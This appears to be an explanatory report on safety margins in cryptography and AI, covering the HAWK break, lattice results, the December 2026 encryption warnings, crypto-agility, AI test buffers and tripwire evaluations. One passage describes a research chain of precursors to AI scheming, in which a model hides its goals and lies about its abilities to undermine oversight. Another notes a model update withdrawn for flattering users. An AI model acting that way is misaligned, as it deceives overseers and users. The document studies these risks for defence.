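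Nobody outside the competition had to change anything, because NIST had not yet adopted HAWK and the attack doesn't extend to ML-DSA or the other candidates. NIST compares several schemes for years before choosing, and this practice protected users when HAWK's own margin did not. Green points out that the attack applied well-known tools more thoroughly and used no fundamentally new mathematics. AI models are already very good at this kind of work, so more candidates may fail in the same way.

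### The November results on lattices

On 30 November Anthropic published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve certain problems on structured lattices much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. Structured lattices have extra algebraic regularity, which makes keys smaller and computation quicker. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards already in use, are based on them. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the best practical attacks ignore this regularity, while the new algorithm exploits it.

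The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps it needs grows far more slowly than an exponential as the lattice gets larger. As a simplified example, let *n* be the size of each structured component, and suppose an attack takes *n* raised to the power log₂ *n* steps. With *n* = 256 the attack takes 2^64 steps, and doubling *n* raises that only to 2^81. If the number of steps grew exponentially, doubling *n* would raise it from 2^64 to 2^128. Increasing *n* would therefore add much less safety than designers had counted on.

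The real attack has enormous overheads that this formula leaves out. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a scale it called "galactic". Older attacks on the two standards need far fewer operations, though they are also far beyond practical reach. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components, which increases the number of operations the new attack needs.

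So the key-size margin is intact, but the result weakened the reason for trusting it, which was the belief that the extra structure gives an attacker no real help. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who has long criticised structured lattices, recalls an earlier warning sign on The cr.yp.to blog (2026): a famous 2009 encryption system with the same standard structure is open to a fast quantum attack. That system used a simpler kind of lattice than ML-KEM does, but the new algorithm extends the danger, in theory, to the kind used in the standards.

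CIRG expects further improvements soon but does not know whether they will reach practical key sizes. The panel recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also advises choosing the highest security level each application can support, using hybrids, and standardising more schemes with diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. NIST (2026) replied on 3 December that it had assessed the findings and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to speed up their transition, partly because AI is advancing quickly.

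Protection against a stronger version of this attack would have to come from using diverse algorithms, and key exchange has little of that diversity. The usual hybrid of a lattice scheme and an elliptic curve wouldn't help, since a quantum computer able to run the lattice attack would break the elliptic curve far more easily. The lattice scheme would need to be paired with an algorithm such as HQC, which is unfinished. The elliptic curve may also have become a weaker backup against ordinary computers, if Valsorda is right to infer from the NSA's wording that the undisclosed weaknesses affect the most common curves. Signatures are in a better position because SLH-DSA is ready and Anthropic's findings did not affect it.

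### Buffers in AI testing

AI developers have borrowed the idea of a margin for their tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer tests a model at intervals, and the model may improve between tests. The developer can therefore set the alarm threshold below the dangerous level, so that a model that passes one test can't become dangerous before the next.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) expressed this buffer in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. A new method that gets the same result from half the computing power doubles the effective compute of a given training run. The policy called for a sixfold buffer, so a test should trigger a warning for a model trained with one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. Anthropic was to test again after every fourfold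 increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. If a model had just passed, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test, and the danger would still begin at a level 1.5 times higher.

In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not fully carried this out. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It said its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then rising fairly smoothly with scale. Its revised policy lengthened the interval between tests to six months.

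Following the missed procedure would not have fully solved the problem. To know that a test leaves a sixfold buffer, the tester has to predict how a dangerous capability will grow over the next sixfold increase in effective compute, and nobody can do that reliably. Improvements made after the main training can also use up a buffer measured in training compute without anyone noticing.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) set "alert thresholds" far enough below its critical capability levels that an alert should come before a model reaches them. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further fine-tuning. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for tests at every twofold increase, which leaves less room for a model to change between tests. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5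 Pro had passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. An alert threshold based on judgement is easier to set than a sixfold buffer like Anthropic's, but harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's precise number made it clear when the company had fallen short.

### An illustrative margin

A rough calculation using METR's time horizon shows how large a buffer might need to be. The first factor comes from the 3.6-month doubling time, and the other two are assumptions.

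| What can go wrong | Factor |
|---|---|
| The model improves during the four months between tests | 2.2 |
| Someone finds better prompts or tools after the test | 2 |
| The test underestimates the model | 1.5 |
| All three together | 6.5 |

The factors multiply because each one applies to a horizon that the others have already lengthened. If a developer believes that models become dangerous at a horizon of 200 hours, the alarm should go off at about 31 hours. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, so they would narrowly pass.

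Small changes in the assumptions reverse that result. Errors in the human times alone could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. Using 2.3 instead of 1.5 raises the margin to about 10 and lowers the alarm to 20 hours, which the best models have already passed. Testing every six months instead of every four has almost the same effect. But multiplying the factors assumes that elicitation and measurement are both wrong by the full amount. If the two errors are independent, the usual way of combining uncertainties gives a margin of about 4.8 and an alarm at around 41 hours.

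These figures include no time for building safeguards. If the developer needs another four months after the alarm to install stronger safeguards, the margin rises from 6.5 to 14, and the alarm has to go off at 14 hours. A safeguard that takes a year to build would need an alarm at about three hours. Most models that set off an alarm this early would be harmless for a long time, and staff who see many such alarms may stop taking them seriously. Testing more often and building safeguards faster can reduce the margin without adding risk.

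The total of 6.5 is close to Anthropic's sixfold buffer only by coincidence, because the total refers to the horizon and the buffer refers to training compute. Six times the training compute does not produce six times the horizon, and nobody has a dependable way to convert one into the other.

### Why most AI dangers have no unit

Cryptographers can state a precise margin because the attacker wants to recover a key or forge a signature, and everyone can tell whether an attack has succeeded. The cipher stays the same from year to year and its specification is public, so researchers everywhere can test it. They express their results in rounds or numbers of operations, and physical limits on computing determine roughly which numbers are out of reach. An estimate in these units can still be badly wrong, as HAWK's collapse shows, but because of the units everyone could see within a day how much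 strength HAWK had lost.

For most AI dangers, no one knows where on any scale the danger begins. Experts can describe a model that would meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, but no test score marks the point at which help becomes meaningful. AI has helped novices far more with computer tasks than with laboratory work, so a margin measured on one may not hold for the other. Many benchmarks are also scored from 0 to 100%, a scale on which "half as capable" has no clear meaning. Time horizons avoid this problem, but the 200 hours in the calculation above was a guess.

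The two kinds of margin also protect in different ways. Every extra round makes an attack harder, even if the defenders never learn that one is under way. An early alarm doesn't reduce the model's capabilities, so it prevents harm only if the developer responds.

A few AI risks can be measured in usable units, such as the probability that a model will give a specified harmful answer. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues were usually within a factor of ten, so a developer willing to accept a risk of one in a million could require a forecast below one in ten million, which would cover most of the method's errors.

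## Crypto-agility and the encryption warning of December 2026

When a safety margin runs out, as HAWK's did, someone has to replace the part that failed. How long that takes depends largely on the system's crypto-agility, which engineers determine years earlier, when they design the system. Crypto-agility was tested very publicly in December 2026, when US agencies urged organisations to replace some of the encryption that protects the internet but did not say what was wrong with it.

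### How to replace an algorithm in a running system

NIST's advice is in white paper CSWP 39, *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025). As an example of the work involved, a retailer might have to replace a digital signature algorithm, which lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The retailer's website, payment terminals, software updates and thousands of archived contracts all use the algorithm.

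The retailer starts with an inventory of everywhere it uses cryptography, including inside products it bought. Without one, it might fix its website and forget the terminals. Barker and colleagues suggest starting with the most valuable data and working outwards, using automated tools to find algorithms and key lengths. Suppliers can help by listing the cryptographic components in what they sell.

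Next, each message needs an identifier, a label naming the algorithm in use. Without one, the receiver can't tell old messages from new ones, and everybody has to switch at the same moment. Some protocols, the rules computers follow to communicate, give every algorithm its own label. Others label whole combinations, called cipher suites. Four ciphers, three ways to agree on a key and three signature schemes would need ten separate labels, or up to 36 suite labels. Suites rule out bad combinations in advance, while with separate labels the software has to determine which combinations are acceptable. If a protocol has no labels, any change of algorithm requires a new version of the protocol, which usually takes a standards body a lot of effort.

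The retailer's programs should also keep cryptography behind a modular interface. For example, the checkout program can call a shared library that contains the algorithm for signing receipts. Engineers can then change the algorithm by updating the library and a policy setting, without changing the checkout program. A policy can also treat old and new data differently. An administrator can forbid encrypting with an obsolete cipher but still allow decryption, so that staff can open old files.

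When two computers connect, they have to agree on algorithms that both support. Typically, one sends a list of those it can use, and the other picks the best option its own policy allows. This lets the retailer add the new algorithm before its customers have it. Computers that support the new algorithm start using it straight away, and the rest carry on with the old one.

The retailer must eventually remove the old algorithm, and this is often the hardest part. It can set an expiry date on its old keys, measure how many customers still depend on them, and then switch the algorithm off. This usually disconnects someone, so administrators delay it. Web browsers supported RC4, a flawed cipher, until the engineer Andrei Popov led a campaign against it.

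Barker and colleagues also describe a maturity model with four tiers. At the lowest, "Partial", each team chooses its own cryptography case by case. At "Risk-Informed", management has approved a policy but not everyone follows it. At "Repeatable", automated tools look for weak algorithms and staff regularly test their ability to switch. At "Adaptive", executives track agility alongside financial goals, and developers consider it in every line of code. These tiers mostly describe procedures, and a retailer with excellent procedures could still need five years to change its terminals. The time a trial replacement takes is more informative, and Barker and colleagues do suggest measuring the time and cost of migration.

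Almost none of this work requires knowledge of the coming attack. The retailer's inventory, labels and interfaces would be the same whether the old algorithm was broken by a quantum computer, a student or an AI model. Designers still have to leave room for algorithms that don't exist yet. A post-quantum ML-DSA signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for an RSA signature of similar strength against ordinary computers, so software that reserved only 384 bytes would need rebuilding. Cryptographers must also have designed and tested the replacement algorithm beforehand, because agility doesn't supply one.

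Some equipment can't switch algorithms. Many chips have their algorithms built in at the factory, and the code that checks a device's software at start-up is often permanent. For these cases Barker and colleagues recommend the most conservative algorithms available, so designers have to rely on a safety margin. An organisation with an old system it considers too risky to modify can put a "crypto gateway" in front of it, which adds modern encryption to the data going in and out.

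### How long past replacements took

The record of past transitions is poor. The dates for Triple DES and SHA-1 in this table come from Barker and colleagues:

| Algorithm | Start of the clock | End of the clock | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1998: a purpose-built machine finds a key in under three days | 2005: NIST withdraws the standard | 7 |
| MD5 | 1996: Hans Dobbertin finds a serious flaw in its core | 2011: the internet's standards body rules it out for signatures | 15 |
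| Triple DES | 2001: NIST publishes its successor, AES | 2024: NIST's ban takes effect | 23 |
| SHA-1 | 2005: researchers find it weaker than its designers intended | 2030: NIST's date for removing it completely | 25 |

The intervals start and end at different kinds of event, so they are only roughly comparable. They also measure official decisions, and actual use can continue for longer. MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which condense a file into a short fingerprint. An attacker who can make two files with the same fingerprint may be able to forge a signature. In 2012, a year after the ruling against MD5, investigators discovered Flame, spyware that had used this weakness to pass itself off as a genuine Microsoft product. One of Microsoft's services had still been signing with MD5.

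SHA-1 shows that an algorithm can stay in use after a deadline to stop relying on it. In 2006 NIST urged federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. The deadline for ending every use of SHA-1 is 2030, 20 years later. Some widely used protocols depended on SHA-1 to prove identity, so NIST had to allow exceptions to keep them working.

Most of these delays did little damage that we know of, because the algorithms weakened slowly and visibly. DES, for example, has a 56-bit key, so anyone could estimate when computers would be fast enough to try every possible key. Barker and colleagues write that failures without warning are rare. That was a fair reading of 50 years of history, but HAWK lost most of its value after about 60 hours of work by an AI model. If sudden failures become more common, a 20-year replacement process will be much more dangerous than it used to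 be.

The move to post-quantum cryptography is also larger than any earlier migration, because it replaces every public-key algorithm in use rather than a single algorithm.

### Downgrade attacks and the case against choice

Letting two computers negotiate which algorithm to use creates a serious risk, because an attacker may be able to make them choose a weak one. This is called a downgrade attack.

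Logjam, an attack that researchers published in 2015, worked this way against TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. In the 1990s, US export rules had led software makers to include deliberately weak encryption for foreign customers, and many servers still accepted it long after the rules changed. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server could alter the browser's opening message so that it requested only the weak option. The server would agree, and the attacker could then break the 512-bit key exchange and read the traffic without the user or the website's owner seeing anything wrong.

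TLS had a check against this kind of tampering. At the end of the negotiation, both computers used their new key to protect a summary of the messages they had exchanged, and then compared summaries. But an attacker who had broken the weak key exchange knew that key and could forge the summary. Barker and colleagues therefore advise that the protection for a negotiation be at least as strong as the algorithms it may select.

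WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections designed by Jason Donenfeld, uses one fixed set of algorithms, so an attacker cannot force a connection to use a weaker one. Its code is also much shorter than that of older rivals, which makes mistakes easier to find. But if one of the algorithms fails, the developers must release a new version and every user must install it.

This works well when one organisation controls both ends of a connection. A company with 500 laptops can update all of them in a weekend, but a public website has to serve browsers that its owner does not control. If a server accepts both the old and the new version during a changeover, an attacker can try to force a connection to use the old one, so the designers still have to solve the downgrade problem.

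The two approaches have more in common than it seems. Barker and colleagues also warn against needless options, which add bugs and rarely get tested, and want developers to remove obsolete algorithms. TLS 1.3, the current version, launched with five cipher suites, after earlier versions had accumulated hundreds. One well-tested replacement that is already installed is more useful against an unforeseen attack than a long list of old algorithms, any of which could become the weak option that an attack like Logjam exploits.

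### A migration with deadlines

The US government already had a timetable for moving to post-quantum cryptography when the warning came in December 2026. An executive order of June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by 31 December 2030 and for digital signatures by 31 December 2031, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). Agencies have until 2035 to finish the rest of the transition, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026).

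The White House budget office (OMB) followed with *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), which directs each agency to put its critical technology first and draw up a plan. The instructions exclude national security systems, such as classified networks, for which the NSA sets the rules. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that those systems face an earlier deadline of 1 January. Private companies set their own dates. In March, Google had moved its recommended deadline to 2029, a year before the one most organisations were using.

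Key agreement comes before signatures in the move to post-quantum cryptography because attackers can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, which is the problem behind Mosca's inequality. Signatures don't have that problem, since an attacker gains nothing by collecting them early. The move to post-quantum signatures is also further behind. CyberScoop reports that most products on a federal list of quantum-ready technology have post-quantum key agreement but still lack post-quantum signatures.

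Planners chose this order with quantum computers in mind. If someone found a way to break the older algorithms with ordinary computers, the deadlines could be years too late, and leaving signatures until last would be much riskier.

### The warnings of 2 to 5 December

Rumours had spread that AI was close to settling P versus NP, a mathematical question with implications for encryption. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published its theoretical attack on structured lattices, and independent cryptographers explained that it was impractical. This scare had just subsided among people who followed the subject when the next one began.

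On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA published an advisory and a press release. NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that weakened some cryptography now in use, and that owners of national security systems should "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office described the same discoveries and said they did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the call for speed. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

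The agencies withheld nearly everything an outsider would need to judge the danger. As Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, the NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms, or say whether the discoveries went beyond those already public.

According to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), the advisory told operators to make an inventory, switch off weak options in TLS, set up new authorities to issue certificates, reissue certificates, re-sign software, and update firmware, the permanent software inside devices. Operators were to closely watch anything they couldn't fix. The NSA also asked for enough spare memory and processing power to allow further changes of algorithm. Most of this is ordinary crypto-agility, and Barker and colleagues had recommended much of it a year earlier.

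Matishak and Martin noticed that the NSA wanted operators to remove several methods common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. But the NSA does not approve any of those methods for national security systems, so their inclusion did not prove that anyone had broken them. The agency also suggested that 3,072-bit RSA, an older algorithm, could serve as a stopgap. On the same day, Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that organisations should assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that Prince had received a briefing and could not give details.

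One source of the confusion was the word "immediately" beside the assurance that no immediate threat existed. The two are compatible, since a job that takes years may need to start long before the danger arrives. R Street Institute's Mark Dalton also distinguished starting immediately from finishing immediately, and warned that a rush to finish would cause outages. Some steps must also happen in sequence, because nobody can issue new certificates before the new authority exists. As of September, only 16 post-quantum products had the certification that federal buyers need.

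The other source was Monday's news that Anthropic's lattice attack had raised theoretical doubts about the new standards. On Wednesday the government told everyone to adopt those standards faster. Matishak and Martin could not establish whether its warning was about the lattice research, but anyone who assumed it was would have had good reason to wait to adopt them.

On Thursday 3 December, experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly to new algorithms (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). By then, British and Australian agencies had joined the call for a faster transition (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). NIST published its statement of confidence in the post-quantum standards late that afternoon.

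In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained on Friday that the statement contained no technical details and that NIST had not linked to it from its home page. NIST is responsible for civilian cryptography standards, but most of the useful technical information was coming from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew more had promised secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke. Investors also had to guess, and Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies soared, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

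On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the mathematics of older systems, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with the lattice papers. This settled a question that had caused confusion for the previous three days. The government could presumably have settled it on Wednesday without helping an attacker much. The companies still did not name the algorithms.

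Both companies had expected their own migration to take several more years, but they now plan to complete it by the middle of 2027 and to finish the most important systems before then. This is the strongest public evidence of how seriously they took their findings, because a rushed migration is expensive and they knew the details of those findings. It is only a plan, though, and the companies had an interest in appearing responsible. A US official tried to calm fears, telling Caputo and colleagues that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people did not need to hoard food.

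### Whether to pause the research

Research that finds weaknesses can help attackers as well as defenders, which raises the question of whether companies should pause it. Anthropic and OpenAI argued in their joint statement that testing models before release gives defenders time to act, and that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attempts to break them. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

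There is a reasonable case for a pause, because each new weakness is dangerous until organisations finish migrating, and some federal systems may not finish until 2035. A thief who stole the findings could attack years before most victims had a defence. The companies accept part of this argument, since they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and kept their methods secret.

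The value of a pause depends largely on how far the companies are ahead of their rivals. If rivals could find the same weaknesses within a year, a pause would keep defenders ignorant for most of that year and delay attackers very little. If rivals were five years behind, a pause could cover much of the migration. The companies have not published exact dates for their discoveries, which makes the gap harder for outsiders to estimate. But two companies reached such findings separately in recent months, which suggests the gap is short. A pause would also stop researchers from testing the post-quantum replacements while organizations are hurrying to install them.

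### What the episode tests

Defenders had to act on a threat they could not inspect, though this made little practical difference for most of them. Dalton points out that the remedy is the same however serious the disclosure turns out to be. An administrator who knew exactly which algorithm was weak might do the work in a different order, but would still need the same inventory, certificates and software.

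Organisations could begin replacing their encryption as soon as the warning came because the replacement already existed. NIST had started looking for post-quantum algorithms in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. If it had waited for the 2026 warning and then taken the same eight years, organisations would have had nothing to install until 2034.

NIST developed its new standards to prepare for quantum computers, but AI models exposed the 2026 weaknesses by finding new mathematics. The standards helped anyway, partly by luck, because they rest on different mathematical problems from the old ones. If the models had instead found a practical weakness in structured lattices, even organisations with perfectly agile systems would have had no finished backup to switch to for key exchange.

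A false alarm would also have done little harm. Federal agencies already had to migrate by 2035, so an exaggerated warning would only have made them do the work sooner. Persuading people to act on secret evidence is much harder when the work would be useless if the evidence were wrong. The week in December is therefore weak evidence of whether companies would accept a burdensome new safeguard on the word of an intelligence agency.

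The episode is not strictly a test of preparing for an unobserved capability, either. The threat was unspecified for most defenders, but researchers at two companies had seen what their models could do and had told the government. Someone who understood the weaknesses could therefore check that the recommended replacement avoided them, which is impossible when nobody has observed the capability. The outcome is also unknown, since most organisations had barely started by 5 December and no one had reported an attack.

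### What carries over to AI safeguards

The modular interface is the part of crypto-agility that carries over best to AI safeguards. Many AI developers screen requests and answers with classifiers, which are separate models trained to recognise dangerous content. If attackers find a way past a classifier, the developer can train and install a new one without retraining the main model. If the protection were built only into the main model, the developer would have to change that model and then check that everything else still worked.

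A replacement classifier is harder to trust than a replacement cipher. Cryptographers spend years attacking a new cipher before anyone relies on it, while a developer may have only days to test a new classifier. The new classifier may block legitimate requests or miss harmful ones in ways that the old one did not. It also needs examples of what to look for, so a developer can prepare the interface before a new danger appears but usually can't train the classifier until somebody has described it.

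When people use a model through a company's servers, the company can revoke access much as it would revoke a certificate. It can close an account, remove a tool or restrict a capability to approved users. Anthropic and OpenAI are relying on this control as they increase safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They can apply these safeguards to both commercial and internal models because they control the systems that run them. Commercial pressure can still slow the companies down, just as server administrators kept obsolete algorithms to avoid losing customers.

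Developers can also roll back to an earlier model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. Rollback is a good defence against a newly discovered capability if the earlier model lacks it, but it doesn't help if the capability was there all along and testers have only just brought it out. Old models can also create a problem like Logjam. If a company keeps an older model with weaker safeguards available for customers who depend on it, attackers can choose that model. The company has to update the safeguards on every model it offers or retire the old ones.

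None of this works for released model weights. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't install a new classifier on their computers, cut off their access or make them go back to an earlier version. The closest parallel in cryptography is a chip with a fixed algorithm, but the owner of a weak chip usually wants to replace it, while someone misusing a model wants to keep it and can remove its safeguards. The advice for permanent hardware still applies, and the developer needs a large safety margin before release because nobody can correct the choice later.

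## Tripwire evaluations

A developer that cannot take back a release needs to know beforehand what the model can do. Tripwire evaluations can give useful warning of a dangerous capability only if someone has defined that capability clearly, and early definitions were vague. OpenAI's first framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" for someone with basic training, and Anthropic's first policy referred to a model that would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe. Two careful testers could design different tests from either phrase and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

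### What makes a good tripwire

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, collected these definitions and proposed more precise ones. The companies had not explained how they chose theirs. Karnofsky thought their haste was reasonable, since thorough research could have taken years while models kept improving, but wanted the choices out in the open where people could argue about them. A tripwire should meet five criteria:

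1. There is a plausible account of how a model with the capability would endanger society if its developer released it widely without special safeguards.
2. Reducing the risk could require difficult safeguards. If a quick, cheap fix exists, the developer can simply apply it.
3. Without those safeguards, the damage could be very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion.
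4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a test.
5. The capability might appear fairly soon.

The third criterion excludes some familiar worries. A model could be very useful for fraud, for instance, but banks would notice the first cases and improve their checks before the losses became enormous.

Six capabilities made the list. The right-hand column gives the most demanding test that Karnofsky suggests for each.

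| Capability | Demanding test |
|---|---|
| Guide a nonexpert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty |
| Help a moderately resourced state develop far more damaging weapons | People with some expertise attempt harmless tasks that normally need top experts |
| Raise such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Professionals attempt very difficult attacks on partners who have agreed to them |
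| Greatly speed up the discovery of serious software flaws | Researchers who look for such flaws use the model, and testers measure whether they find many more |
| Make professional persuasion much cheaper | A persuasion expert uses the model to try to beat the best known cost per changed vote |
| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | The model attempts tasks from researchers' real jobs, and the developer watches for faster progress |

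Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, based the list on informal damage estimates and conversations with experts, and accepted that further analysis might remove some of the six capabilities or add others. He considers the case for the two cyber capabilities weaker than for some others. The harm from past espionage is hard to price, and although major cyberattacks have cost tens of billions of dollars in some years, many years had no such attacks.

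The tests in the right-hand column are what Karnofsky calls limit evals. A limit eval is the hardest test of a capability that a developer could, in principle, run within about a year and use to make decisions. If a model does well on it, the developer should assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the capability. The model may still be harmless in messier real-world conditions, but the developer would have no practical way left to find out.

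The Nth Country Experiment is a precedent for testing people's ability to make a weapon without letting them make one. Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, challenged new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information.

### From a threat to a test

The first capability in the table is replacing an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and even fewer of them would want to. A model with this capability would make that expertise available to anyone who could use the model. The danger also depends on other defences. For example, strict controls on who can order synthetic DNA might keep the risk low even if such a model existed.

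In Karnofsky's full definition, the user has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no relevant expertise, and the model has to advise this person as well as a human expert would. A model that helps only trained virologists wouldn't meet this definition, nor would one that answers exam questions but can't work out why an experiment failed.

The capability also meets the other criteria. Covid-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars, so the potential damage is high enough. The safeguards are hard to build because the developer would have to stop determined users from tricking the model into helping and thieves from copying its weights.

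The limit eval uses harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps of making the weapon. Testers compare novices who use the model against a group that has only textbooks and the internet. This testing is still slow and expensive, and Karnofsky describes cheaper options.

One kind of tripwire evaluation needs no AI. A human expert plays the part of a future model and advises novices by text message, while a control group works alone. The testers learn which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, years before a model can give it. The experiment also checks the threat model, because if a real expert can't guide novices through the work by text message, a model with the same knowledge probably can't either.

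Testers can then turn the transcripts into questions, for example by showing a model a photograph of a participant's work and asking what went wrong. The easiest tests to run are multiple-choice questions that a computer can mark. Answering them is much easier than the dangerous task, so a model that does badly is unlikely to be able to replace an expert, but a high score is little evidence that it could.

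Tests that are easy to run vary a lot in quality. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares several that developers use and rates the Virology Capabilities Test as substantially more informative than the others. That test covers practical laboratory problems, and expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

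Small design choices can also hide an effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% overall, but made no real difference on one long virology exercise. The researchers suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. Participants therefore didn't have to find the method, which may have been the step where AI would have helped.

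### Capabilities that have to come first

A test that is easy to run is most useful if it looks for a component that the dangerous capability requires. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, call such components precursory capabilities. They took the idea from nuclear safety, where engineers draw trees of the events that could lead to an accident. In their example, a thief who wants to rob a vault has to be able to pick the lock. That requires knowledge of locks and skill with tools, and skill with tools requires being able to hold them.

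Pistillo and Stix apply the same reasoning to scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. They describe a chain of precursors, in which a model must be able to reason about itself and about other people's power over it before it can reason about undermining their oversight. Later in the chain, it can hide its goals or lie about its abilities, and eventually do so even under strong oversight. Pistillo and Stix want developers to report each precursor to a government AI safety institute when they first detect it, before releasing the model. They present the chain as an illustration and say it is incomplete.

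This approach works only if people can identify the chain beforehand. That is easiest for something humans already do, because they can describe the steps, but even then it is hard to know which steps will stop a beginner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial in which 55% of the participants managed to grow cells with only the internet. The usual assumption before the trial was that novices would find this difficult, since people normally learn it from a mentor. Anyone who had chosen cell culture as the key barrier would have been monitoring a step that many novices can manage without AI. The later steps were much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested.

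Developers have no past attempts to learn from when they work out which abilities an unobserved capability would require. By 2024, three developers had each broken down autonomy, a model's ability to operate and sustain itself without human help, into components. Pistillo and Stix report that Anthropic listed eight, OpenAI seven and Google DeepMind two. Only acquiring resources and making or maintaining copies of itself appear on all three lists. Anthropic included deceiving people and exploiting software flaws, while OpenAI included self-improvement. The companies may not have intended their lists to be complete, but they clearly did not agree on which abilities must come first.

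A chain can also fail because there is another way to reach the same result. For example, a model that can't explain a manual technique can direct its user to a video. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A missing precursor is therefore reassuring only if neither the user nor another tool or model can supply it.

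### The arithmetic of one test

Even a well-designed test makes mistakes. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. Its test raises an alarm for 80% of models that have the capability and, wrongly, for 10% of models that don't. For 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Has the capability | Lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
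| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |

If the test raises no alarm, the chance that the model has the capability is 20 out of 830, or about 2.4%. If it does raise an alarm, the chance is 80 out of 170, or about 47%. A model that sets off the alarm is still slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous, because safe models are so much more common that, although few of them set off the alarm, they outnumber the dangerous models that do.

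Suppose the developer counts any risk below 5% as low, and a government would need to be 90% sure of the danger before it imposed burdensome rules. Without an alarm, the developer can say the risk is low. An alarm leaves the developer in the grey zone, where it can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high.

The developer could try to get out of the grey zone with a better test. For an alarm to raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 90%, it has to be 81 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one. In the example, it is only eight times as likely. If the test still caught 80% of dangerous models, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1%.

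Another option is to add a second test. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, a second alarm would raise the chance that the model has the capability from 47% to 88%. But two tests of biological knowledge will often share a weakness, such as leaving out laboratory work, and then a second alarm raises the chance much less.

The result also depends on what the developer believed beforehand, and that belief should change as models improve. The same test gives these results for different starting points:

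| Chance before the test | After no alarm | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 77% |
| 50% | 18% | 89% |

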